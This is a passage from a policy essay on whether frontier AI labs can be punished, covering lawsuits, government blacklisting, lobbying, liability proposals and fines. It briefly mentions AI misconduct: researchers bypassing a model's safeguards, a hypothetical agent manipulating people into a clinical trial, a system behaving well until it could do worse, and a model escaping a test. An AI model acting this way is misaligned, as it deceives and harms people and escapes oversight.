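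Most of that record comes from federal criminal cases, so it is an imperfect guide to a state civil suit. The closest precedent is probably Facebook's 2011 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, which carried no fine but made the $5 billion penalty of 2019 possible. A small payment from OpenAI now would matter much less if the company also agrees to a court order with clear duties and heavy penalties for violations. If it only makes another set of general promises, California will have little more than it had in 2025.

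Clear duties are hard to write for a technology that changes this quickly. An order that specifies how OpenAI must isolate today's agents could be out of date within a year, while one that requires "adequate" safeguards would leave the state to argue again about what "adequate" means. The order would probably need to let an outside expert update the requirements, which OpenAI has good reason to resist.

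## Are frontier labs too important to punish?

Frontier labs are important enough that a government would hesitate to shut one down, but they can still face large fines or lose a product for a few weeks. In 2026 the US government blacklisted Anthropic, then issued an order that took its two newest models offline. But neither action punished a breach of AI safety law, and both suggest that a lab's treatment can depend on its relations with the administration.

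### What would fall with a lab?

Officials spared HSBC because they feared its trouble would spread through the financial system. A frontier lab holds no deposits, but many other companies have borrowed and built on the assumption that it will keep growing.

Anthropic's finances are the best documented because it has filed to sell shares to the public. It told investors that its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*). By the end of October its sales were running at about $81 billion a year. It has also committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). That is about 11 years of revenue at October's rate.

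Some of its suppliers have taken on debt to meet this demand. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, an investor newsletter by capefearadvisors, describes a company that bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and owes about $35 billion. The chipmaker Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, got more than half of its record profits in a recent quarter from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026). Much of that presumably came from Amazon's stake rising in value.

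These links matter much more for some penalties than for others. A $5 billion fine would cost Anthropic about three weeks of revenue, and Anthropic would still pay its suppliers. If a court stopped all its sales for six months, Anthropic would lose about $40 billion in revenue while still owing payments on its leases, and the lenders behind those leases might well lose money.

The fall in share prices in autumn 2026 gives officials another reason for caution. Technology shares had plunged by the start of November, according to the Chinese news agency Cailian Press (2026). An attorney general who sought a drastic order against a lab at such a time could expect to be blamed for any further fall.

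### Would the government rescue one?

The Trump administration has so far denied that the AI boom endangers the wider economy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed talk of "systemic" risk in October, according to *US Treasury Secretary Bessent dismisses AI bubble fears* (Ruberry, 2026). He had ruled out a bailout a month earlier, according to an investment blog post, *The credit cracks are spreading from empty offices to the AI boom* (Mark, 2026). After shares fell, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said cash-rich companies already held the weaker ones' shares and debt and could buy or fund any that got into trouble, Cailian Press reported.

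In the HSBC case, the Treasury would not say whether a criminal case would endanger the financial system. Bessent's statement would make it awkward for the Justice Department to cite that risk as a reason not to prosecute a lab. But finance ministers seldom say publicly that they are worried, and a promise to refuse a bailout is easy to make before anyone needs one.

Critics of the industry therefore want politicians to commit early to resisting a bailout. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report for the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare to resist demands for one. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public money for the industry under all circumstances.

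OpenAI has given them some grounds for suspicion. The People United's *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from a political action committee, lists a call by Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, for a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt, and a request to the White House for tax credits and loans. The letter leaves out that Friar withdrew the word almost at once in November 2025, and that Sam Altman then said OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres.

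A government stake in a lab could weaken enforcement even without a bailout. President Trump told TIME in September 2026 that he would not nationalise the labs but might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). OpenAI had reportedly offered the government 5% in July. *What Happens If OpenAI Dies?* (Tiarsmith, 2026) puts OpenAI's valuation that summer at $852 billion.

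Suppose the government held 5% at that price and fined OpenAI $1 billion. If the case lowered OpenAI's value by 2%, the government's shares would lose about $850 million, nearly as much as the fine. A state attorney general would not have this conflict, since the state would own no shares.

### The Pentagon replaces a supplier

The US military came to depend on one lab, Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The next month, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reported that American forces were using Anthropic's technology in the war against Iran.

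Dependence on its products did not protect Anthropic. Its contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On March 3 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its products removed within 180 days, according to the timeline in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

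Dependence on Claude seems to have been part of the motive. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said its leaders were alarmed to be "so dependent on a software provider" with no alternative, Fortune (2026) reported. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other leading developers. An Oracle executive quoted in Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026) said officials wanted to replace Anthropic with four model providers. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models. The department had reason to make the change sound easy, but even a slower move would mean that the military can replace a lab in months.

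While the government and Anthropic were in court, officials drafted policies to let agencies use Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, because no other lab had an equivalent. The government may therefore depend less on any particular lab than on whichever lab is best at something it needs.

Two courts then reached different results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Her order allowed the Pentagon to stop buying Claude but blocked the wider campaign, including a ban on military contractors doing even unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

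In September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority thought it reasonable to fear that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

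Anthropic says the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business, but its sales kept growing, so it could withstand losing the Pentagon as a customer. The Pentagon's AI pilot programme, which Anthropic shared with three rivals, was worth $200 million, or 0.25% of Anthropic's yearly sales at October's rate. The ban on dealing with contractors could have done much more damage, and Judge Lin stopped that part of the blacklisting.

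### Less than three weeks without Fable

The second clash began on June 12, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everyone.

No court or regulator described in earlier sections has stopped a lab's product so quickly. The order required neither a trial nor a finding that Anthropic had broken a safety law. After two weeks the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, and on June 30 it lifted the remaining controls.

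Competition with China is one plausible reason for the quick retreat. According to Fortune (2026), a Commerce spokesman said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI while protecting its security. The longer an American model stays offline, the more reason customers abroad have to try a Chinese one. This is a much stronger argument against long bans than against fines, which leave the model on sale.

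Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, advised affected businesses that they could keep working by switching models, though they might need to repeat compliance checks first. But one alternative it named was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8. The June order therefore tested how customers cope with losing a lab's best models, which is easier than losing access to all of them.

### Favour and disfavour

Both actions hurt Anthropic, but they would do little to deter lawbreaking. A penalty deters a lab only if the lab expects to lose more by breaking the law than by obeying it. Suppose a blacklisting costs $2 billion, and a lab has a 10% chance of being blacklisted whether or not it follows safety law. It expects to lose $200 million either way, so obeying the law saves it nothing. If refusing military work raises the chance to 30%, a lab cautious enough to refuse expects to lose an extra $400 million.

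The Pentagon's treatment of OpenAI suggests that favour played a larger role. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, OpenAI took over from Anthropic after accepting the Pentagon's terms, then hastily added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. The two companies' contracts may still differ in ways that matter to the military.

A lab that fears disfavour has a strong incentive to please whoever is in office. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that open hostility with the administration could have obstructed Anthropic's share sale. By late September, Amodei was having dinner with Trump, who said in an interview afterwards that Amodei's views were much different from how the media portrayed them. In the same interview, Trump warned that labs whose agents breached government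 websites could face penalties "not going to be acceptable to them", but added that he did not have to destroy the industry.

Political favour is therefore a separate risk from size. An administration could spare a lab that has broken the law or punish one that hasn't, and its treatment of either could change at the next election. Small developers are less likely to attract a president's anger, but they can't send senior staff to Washington over a weekend, as Anthropic did in June.

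### Who runs the tests?

Officials also hold back when they can't judge the facts without the company's help. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promises the government early access to its most capable models, technical staff to work alongside official testers, and a significant amount of computing power for their research. This should improve the tests, but it also means the government will rely partly on Anthropic's help to examine the company, and Anthropic could in principle withdraw that help.

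The evidence behind the June order came from outside the lab, from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells rival models, and analysts disagreed about whether it reported the problem out of concern or to gain an advantage.

Anthropic says it then tested several weaker models, including one from China, and all of them could reproduce the most serious result in Amazon's report. If so, officials imposed one of the year's harshest measures over something weaker models could also do. Anthropic also says government researchers tested its safeguards and agreed they were extremely strong. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed a letter defending the model, complained that "there's nothing open and public" about how the government decides such cases. A regulator that can't run its own tests may be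 too lenient with a lab it trusts and too harsh when a rival brings a complaint.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The labs' lobbying budgets are growing fast from a low base. Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025. At its current sales, Anthropic takes in $3 million every 20 minutes, so it could afford to spend far more on lobbying.

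Election spending is far larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict state AI laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly. Anthropic has funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

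Regulatory capture is the process by which an industry gets regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies shaping which issues get attention, 13 described direct advocacy, and nine described companies controlling the information that officials receive. The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none at all. The interviews record what the experts believed in 2024 and can't show how much the companies' influence changed any law.

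Influence shows most clearly in the laws themselves. Opponents of SB 53, for example, got its maximum penalty cut before it passed. There is much less evidence that lobbying has stopped a case. California still sued OpenAI, although an elected attorney general who sues a lab could become the next target of a well-funded campaign.

### Few targets and many enforcers

Frontier labs are easier to pursue than the average large company. There are perhaps ten of them, so an investigator doesn't have to search for suspects. They are also politically exposed. Polling cited by TIME found that 71% of Americans oppose building data centres. That isn't the same as wanting to punish the labs, but it suggests that an official could gain votes by suing one.

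No single government can grant a lab leniency everywhere, either. If a penalty would do $10 billion of damage to the American economy, federal officials would have to answer for all of it, while a state with 2% of the economy would bear about $200 million. Most state attorneys general therefore have less reason than the Justice Department to worry about economic damage. California has the most to lose because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there, yet it was the first state to sue over the Hugging Face attack.

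Rivals can also take over much of a lab's work. If a lab stops selling, its customers can switch to a competitor, whereas a bank's failure may frighten depositors into withdrawing their money from healthy banks too. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made this argument against bailouts in November 2025, saying that America had at least five major frontier labs and that others would replace any that failed. But later that month he warned that a reversal in AI investment could cause a recession and that the country couldn't afford to go backwards.

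Both statements can be true, because rivals could serve a failed lab's users if they had enough chips, but nobody would have to take over its $900 billion of commitments. The rivals would also need to keep operating themselves. If a court ruled that a testing practice used by every lab was illegal and banned it immediately, customers would have no better lab to switch to.

### Which penalties do these facts limit?

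| Penalty | What would hold an enforcer back | How far is a frontier lab protected? |
|---|---|---|
| A fine of a few billion dollars | Low legal maximums and the difficulty of proof | Hardly at all by its importance |
| Taking one model offline for a few weeks | Complaints from customers, competition with China | Little, as Anthropic found in June |
| Losing military contracts | The time needed to switch suppliers | Less as the Pentagon adds suppliers |
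| Prosecuting a manager | Proof of personal guilt, political ties | Little by its economic weight |
| Stopping all sales or training for months | Suppliers' debts, customers, competition with China | Substantially |

The labs' economic importance probably limits fines only at amounts far above what the law allows. California can seek $1 million for a violation of SB 53, and nobody could seriously argue that a fine of that size would endanger the economy. "Too big to jail" therefore explains little about why a lab's fines are small. Legislators could raise the maximum a thousandfold before the labs' economic importance became the main obstacle to larger fines.

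The ceiling matters for long shutdowns, which an enforcer might need if a lab kept running dangerous tests after paying its fines. A lab that expects the government to back down within weeks can wait. But a judge could close Wren, the 20-person developer, for six months without disrupting lenders, the military or the stock market, and it probably wouldn't reopen.

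## Do private lawsuits press harder on large labs than on small developers?

Measured in dollars, private lawsuits press harder on large labs than on small developers. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one private suit, while no frontier lab has received a lasting fine from regulators' privacy and consumer cases over AI. But a much smaller claim can do more damage to a small developer, and some people harmed by the labs can't sue or choose not to.

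### Why claimants look for rich defendants

A private claimant can sue without an official's permission and has no reason to worry about the economy or an election. But an injured person usually needs a lawyer. In American injury cases, lawyers commonly work for a share of the winnings, often a third, so they care a lot about whether the defendant can pay.

Suppose a claim is worth $10 million, costs $1 million to bring and has a 40% chance of success. Against a frontier lab, the lawyer's expected fee is about $1.3 million, so the case is worth taking. Against Wren, the 20-person developer with $100,000 in the bank, the expected fee is about $13,000, far less than the cost of bringing the case. Being judgment-proof therefore protects Wren from being sued as well as from paying most of the damages.

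*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup sold mainly to Westerners. It ran on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business had used Manus in a way that injured someone, Ball thinks Anthropic would have been by far the easiest target for a lawsuit, however little it had to do with the injury.

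A claimant who wants to stop a competitor has reason to sue even if the competitor has little money. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, sued a startup called ROSS Intelligence for using Westlaw's case summaries to train a rival search tool. ROSS closed in 2021, saying the lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. In September 2026, more than five years after ROSS closed, an appeals court ruled that the copying was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (November 2026).

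### What a claimant has to prove

To prove negligence, a claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injury.

A lab can dispute each step. One woman's suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation may be easier to argue in a suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to reduce her anti-seizure medication before she died.

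A lab can't always defend itself by showing that it did what every other lab does. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio. Few tugs had one, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that negligence is too narrow for AI. After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver needed such a large car. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether a lab ran the standard tests before releasing a model, but not whether it should have released the model at all.

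American courts already apply strict liability, where taking care is no defence, to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The claimant must still prove that the activity caused the harm and that the harm was a foreseeable result of what makes the activity dangerous.

### The record by December 2026

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books it had downloaded got final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. It shows how much private claimants can recover when the law sets damages for each violation. A copyright owner can claim between $750 and $150,000 per work without proving any loss. With roughly 480,000 books at issue, a court could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion. Anthropic settled for about $3,000 a book.

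Anthropic's settlement is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53, California's frontier AI law. When Anthropic agreed to it in September 2025, the sum equaled about three and a half months of revenue, with sales running at a little over $5 billion a year. At October 2026 rates, it equals only about a week of revenue. A lab that grows this quickly gains a lot by delaying payment.

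The safety cases have produced much less so far. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five private suits against OpenAI in two days of October. One is a proposed class action (a single suit on behalf of many people) over children's data. The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its co-counsel filed the other four for people allegedly harmed by OpenAI's products, after a dozen earlier complaints. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died after conversations with ChatGPT. On December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

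If all 16 of the group's cases ended in payments of $10 million each, the total would be $160 million, or about 28 hours of revenue for a lab that takes in $50 billion a year.

Character.AI, a startup whose companion chatbots were popular with teenagers, was far less able to absorb legal payouts. Its revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, so a single $10 million payment would have equaled nearly two months of peak revenue. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy and put itself up for sale. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

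The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) reports, citing the chief executive's court declaration, that the company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month, more than it earned from all sources in its best month. It would have lost money even if nobody had sued. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, argues that many AI companies have similar costs, but the biggest can keep raising money or subsidise AI with advertising revenue. But investors are presumably less willing to rescue a company facing several lawsuits over deaths.

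Bankruptcy also hurts the people suing, because it generally pauses their lawsuits and makes them wait for payment alongside the company's other creditors. Character.AI owes more than $50 million, and Disney's opening bid in its auction is $20 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If the sale raised no more than that and every creditor ranked equally, each would get less than 40 cents on the dollar.

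Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, sued the startup, its two founders and Google, which had rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Suing Google gave her a defendant that was unlikely to run out of money. The parties settled without disclosing a sum.

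| Defendant | Size | Claim | Latest position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier lab | Pirated books | Settled | $1.5 billion |
| OpenAI | Frontier lab | Deaths and mental-health harm | Undecided on December 1 | None so far |
| Character.AI, its founders and Google | Startup and technology giant | Death of Garcia's son | Settled | Undisclosed |
| ROSS Intelligence | Startup | Copied case summaries | Lost on fair use | Closed before the ruling |

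Four cases can't establish a pattern, and the two copyright cases are weak evidence of what a court would award for an unsafe product. But the four cases are consistent with the arithmetic, because the largest known payment came from a frontier lab that could easily afford it, while both startups are bankrupt or no longer exist.

### Claims that never reach a verdict

Private suits depend on a victim who is willing to sue. Hugging Face had an obvious grievance against OpenAI after the July attack, but became its partner instead of suing. A state can bring a case, as California did, when the victim would rather keep a business relationship.

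Other victims gave up the right to sue in court when they accepted a company's terms of service. Many companies' terms send disputes to arbitration, a private hearing without a jury, and often forbid class actions. If a million subscribers each lose $20, a class action is worth $20 million, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $20. Small developers can use the same clauses, though they gain less because they have fewer customers. The clauses don't always work. A federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration, but dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

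Most claims that go ahead end in dismissal or settlement, and many settlements are secret. In June 2026, YouTube and Google settled a case over social media harms on confidential terms, a month before trial (Patton, 2026, *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial*). This secrecy keeps other families from learning what such a claim is worth. It also makes the punishment claim hard to test, because outsiders can't compare what large and small companies paid for similar injuries.

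Finally, even the richest lab would be judgment-proof in a large enough disaster, because it couldn't pay the damages. If an AI system killed a million people and a court valued each life at $10 million, the damages would be $10 trillion, about 12 times what OpenAI was worth in the summer of 2026.

### Weil's proposal

Weil wants courts to hold frontier labs strictly liable and to make them pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Courts would charge for those risks by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation. If an AI system did modest harm that could easily have been far worse, the lab would pay for the risk it took as well as the harm.

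In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab worth $100 billion expects one such near miss, which would do $10 million of harm. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. The lab could not pay $900 billion of that. Since 1,000 near misses are expected for each catastrophe, the court would add $900 billion ÷ 1,000, or $900 million, to the damages for a near miss.

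Now suppose a $200 million safeguard would halve both risks. The table shows how much the lab can expect to save by buying it.

| Expected saving | Compensation only | With punitive damages |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the near miss | $5 million | $5 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $450 million |
| The lab's own losses in a catastrophe | $50 million | $50 million |
| Total | $55 million | $505 million |
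| Is the $200 million safeguard worth buying? | No | Yes |

The safeguard prevents an expected $505 million of harm, so with punitive damages the lab's incentive matches the public's.

Weil accepts that the result depends heavily on how common near misses are. If there were only 10 for each catastrophe, the court would have to add $90 billion, nearly everything the lab owns. If there were five, the lab couldn't pay. Weil suggests that government approval before release may be necessary if near misses are rare. Courts would also have to estimate the ratio of near misses to catastrophes, and nobody yet knows how. A tenfold error would turn $900 million into $9 billion or $90 million.

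### Objections to strict liability

A common objection to strict liability is that it would slow innovation. Weil replies that this would happen only when a system's expected harm starts to rival its benefits, and that society should want a lab to hesitate then. This reply depends on the lab capturing most of the benefits of its products. If a model would bring its users $10 billion of value but earn the lab only $1 billion, then $2 billion of expected liability could keep a worthwhile model off the market, unless the lab could raise its prices.

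In 2024 Anthropic told California legislators that labs should be liable for an actual catastrophe if they had fallen short of best practices. Weil answers that best practices may not be enough while the safety problems are unsolved, and that nobody can sue after a disaster that destroys the courts.

Labs might also move abroad. Weil says they would still be liable for injuring people in countries with strict rules, but concedes that those people might struggle to collect damages. He proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments. He also concedes that liability can't cover indirect harms, such as those that arise when a lab publishes a powerful model and so pushes its rivals to rush.

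American courts might not allow awards this large. In 2003 the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and the punitive damages in the example are 90 times the compensation. A legislature might avoid the problem by imposing a civil penalty instead of punitive damages.

The plan also works only if the victim sues. The Hugging Face attack looks very much like a warning shot, but the victim never went to court, so no judge could have increased its damages.

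### Ball's safe harbour

Ball would protect labs from some of the claims that Weil wants to strengthen. Under his proposal:

1. A government commission licenses private bodies to set safety standards for AI developers.
2. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies it and audits it every year.
3. People injured when someone else misuses a certified developer's model can't sue the developer in tort.
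4. The developer loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the body withdraws its certificate.
5. If the commission finds that a private body was careless, it can revoke the body's licence, and every developer that body certified loses protection.

The last rule gives labs a reason to avoid the most lenient body. Ball also suggests weaker versions, such as protection only for incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage.

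The disagreement with Weil is largely about misuse. Ball compares AI to the telephone, because people cheated by a caller can't sue the phone company. He argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any crime could count as foreseeable, and that juries with no expertise would end up writing the safety standards. About half of what defendants pay in such cases goes to lawyers and administration. Kierans and colleagues instead compare AI to nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm that outsiders cause if security was inadequate. A lab that can monitor and block its users seems closer to the nuclear operator than a developer that can't do either because it publishes its model for anyone to download.

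Ball's protection would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because it leaves labs liable for their own use of models. In 2025 he described a nearly identical case, in which a model escapes from a test and harms strangers, as one where a lab should face liability. His protection also would not block California's suit, because it does not affect consumer-protection law.

The labs could afford certification most easily. If the audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $2 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.004% of it on certification, while Wren would spend half of its revenue. Wren would also benefit little, because few people would bother to sue it. Ball hopes competing bodies will keep prices down and imagines one that specialises in startups whose agents run on modified models.

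A safe harbour for certified labs could put Wren at risk by shifting claims onto the small developers that build on the labs' models. If victims can't sue a certified lab, they will look for another defendant. In the Manus example, that would be the startup that sold the agent or the business that used it.

### What would compulsory insurance do?

Weil's plan would require developers to carry insurance, with the amount based on the most harm each system is likely to do. This would fix much of the judgment-proof problem. For example, Wren's agent has a 10% chance of causing $1 million of harm, so an insurer that adds 30% for its own costs would charge $130,000 a year, about 3% of Wren's revenue. If an $8,000 safety check halves the risk and the insurer can verify it, the premium falls by $65,000, which gives Wren a good reason to buy the check.

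The details of an insurance requirement matter a great deal for small developers. An insurer might spend $50,000 evaluating an AI system before covering it, which is more than 1% of Wren's revenue but trivial next to Condor's $2 billion. Requiring every developer to carry $100 million in cover could put Wren out of business, even though its product could never do that much damage.

Insurers might also refuse to cover AI developers. Ball recalls that uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments unable to afford insurance, and sometimes unable to get it at all. If that happened with AI, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban on developers like Wren. A frontier lab could set aside its own money instead, if the law allowed it. A 1957 law limits the American nuclear industry's liability to the insurance available, and Kierans and colleagues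 suggest offering a similar cap to AI labs that earn certification. Weil objects that a cap helps to compensate victims but does nothing to deter harm above it.

Insurance would also make Wren worth suing. If Wren were insured, a $1 million claim with a 40% chance of success would earn a lawyer about $133,000 on average, instead of $13,000. Wren would face more lawsuits and pay higher premiums after losing them, but a customer who lost $1 million could collect it.

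## Which penalties would a frontier lab be unable to absorb?

A frontier lab could absorb any fine that current AI safety law allows. A very large fine paid in new shares, a prison sentence for a senior manager, or a long ban on running its newest models would be much harder to absorb. Each could deter a lab even if no one was willing to threaten its survival, though each has weaknesses.

### Fines tied to revenue

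Suppose breaking a safety rule lets a developer release a model early and gain an amount equal to 2.5% of its yearly revenue. If the developer expects a 10% chance of punishment, the fine has to be at least 2.5% ÷ 10%, or 25% of yearly revenue, to deter it. That comes to $150 million for a developer with $600 million in yearly revenue and $12.5 billion for a lab with $50 billion.

The lab may still doubt that the government would make it pay $12.5 billion. If it thinks the government would be unwilling to collect more than $10 billion, its expected fine is $1 billion, less than the $1.25 billion it earns from the violation. Doubling the percentage to 50% would double the smaller developer's expected fine but leave the lab's at $1 billion, because the lab's fine is already above the most it thinks it would have to pay.

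Nobody knows how large a fine a frontier lab could absorb, but its cash gives a rough idea. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A $12.5 billion fine would take less than a tenth of that. OpenAI looks more fragile. It lost $13.5 billion on its operations in a single quarter and was struggling to raise money (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). The same fine would nearly double that loss. Perversely, a lab that spends everything it raises is therefore partly protected from cash fines.

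Fast growth also weakens these fines, because the EU bases its 3% maximum on the previous financial year's revenue. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026), so a fine imposed in December 2026 could be at most about $138 million, or 15 hours of revenue at October's rate. If the European Commission waited until January, it could use Anthropic's 2026 revenue, which is on course to exceed $50 billion, and the maximum would rise to about $1.6 billion. A law could avoid this by basing the maximum on revenue from the latest four quarters.

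The usual objection to very large fines is over-deterrence. A lab facing a fine of 25% of revenue under a vague rule might hold back a useful, safe product. The best reply is to reserve the highest percentages for violations that a careful lab can easily avoid, such as hiding an incident it was required to report.

A fine of 25% of revenue would be $1 million for Wren, the 20-person developer with $4 million in revenue and $100,000 in the bank. That would probably close the company, but it would deter the owners little more than a $100,000 fine, because Wren couldn't pay more than that. Courts would need the power to reduce such fines for companies that can't pay.

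### Fines paid in new shares

John Coffee, a Columbia law professor, has long argued for taking large fines in shares instead of cash. Coffee (2022), in *Crime and the Corporation*, gives the example of a company worth $20 billion that a court wants to fine $4 billion. If the company has 100 million shares, worth $200 each, the fine would work like this:

1. The court orders the company to issue 25 million new shares to a fund for crime victims, which then owns 20% of the 125 million shares.
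2. The company has lost no cash, so it is still worth about $20 billion, but each share is now worth only $160.
3. The fund's trustee gradually sells the shares and pays the victims.

The existing shareholders lose $4 billion, but the company can still pay its staff and debts. This removes much of the reason for a penalty ceiling. It also allows much larger fines, because investors value the labs at many times their revenue. The table uses Anthropic's value after its first day of trading in November 2026 (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026) and OpenAI's value from Deutscher (*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

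| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company | $1.75 trillion | $1.25 trillion |
| Yearly revenue at its recent pace | $81 billion | $50 billion |
| A $50 billion fine as a share of revenue | 62% | 100% |
| A $50 billion fine as a share of the company's value | 2.9% | 4% |

If a lab had a 10% chance of being punished, a $50 billion fine would deter violations worth up to $5 billion, while the EU's maximum fine would deter those worth up to $150 million.

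A company could issue shares to pay an ordinary fine, but *Corporate Sanctions and Capital Structure* (Atkinson, 2019) shows in a theoretical model that shareholders of an indebted company do better if it sells assets instead. Some of the fine then falls on workers in the part it sells, who may lose their jobs, and on lenders, who are left with less to back their loans. In this model, shareholders can profit from wrongdoing even if punishment is certain and the fine equals the harm. Atkinson would therefore force companies to pay in shares.

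Coffee suggests that a law might limit the fine to, for example, double the company's gain. That limit would be too low for many white-collar crimes. Coffee (2021), in *Rehabilitating Corporate Criminal Liability*, puts the chance of catching them at probably under 25%, which calls for a penalty of at least four times the gain. With a 25% chance of punishment and a limit of double the gain, the expected fine is only half the gain.

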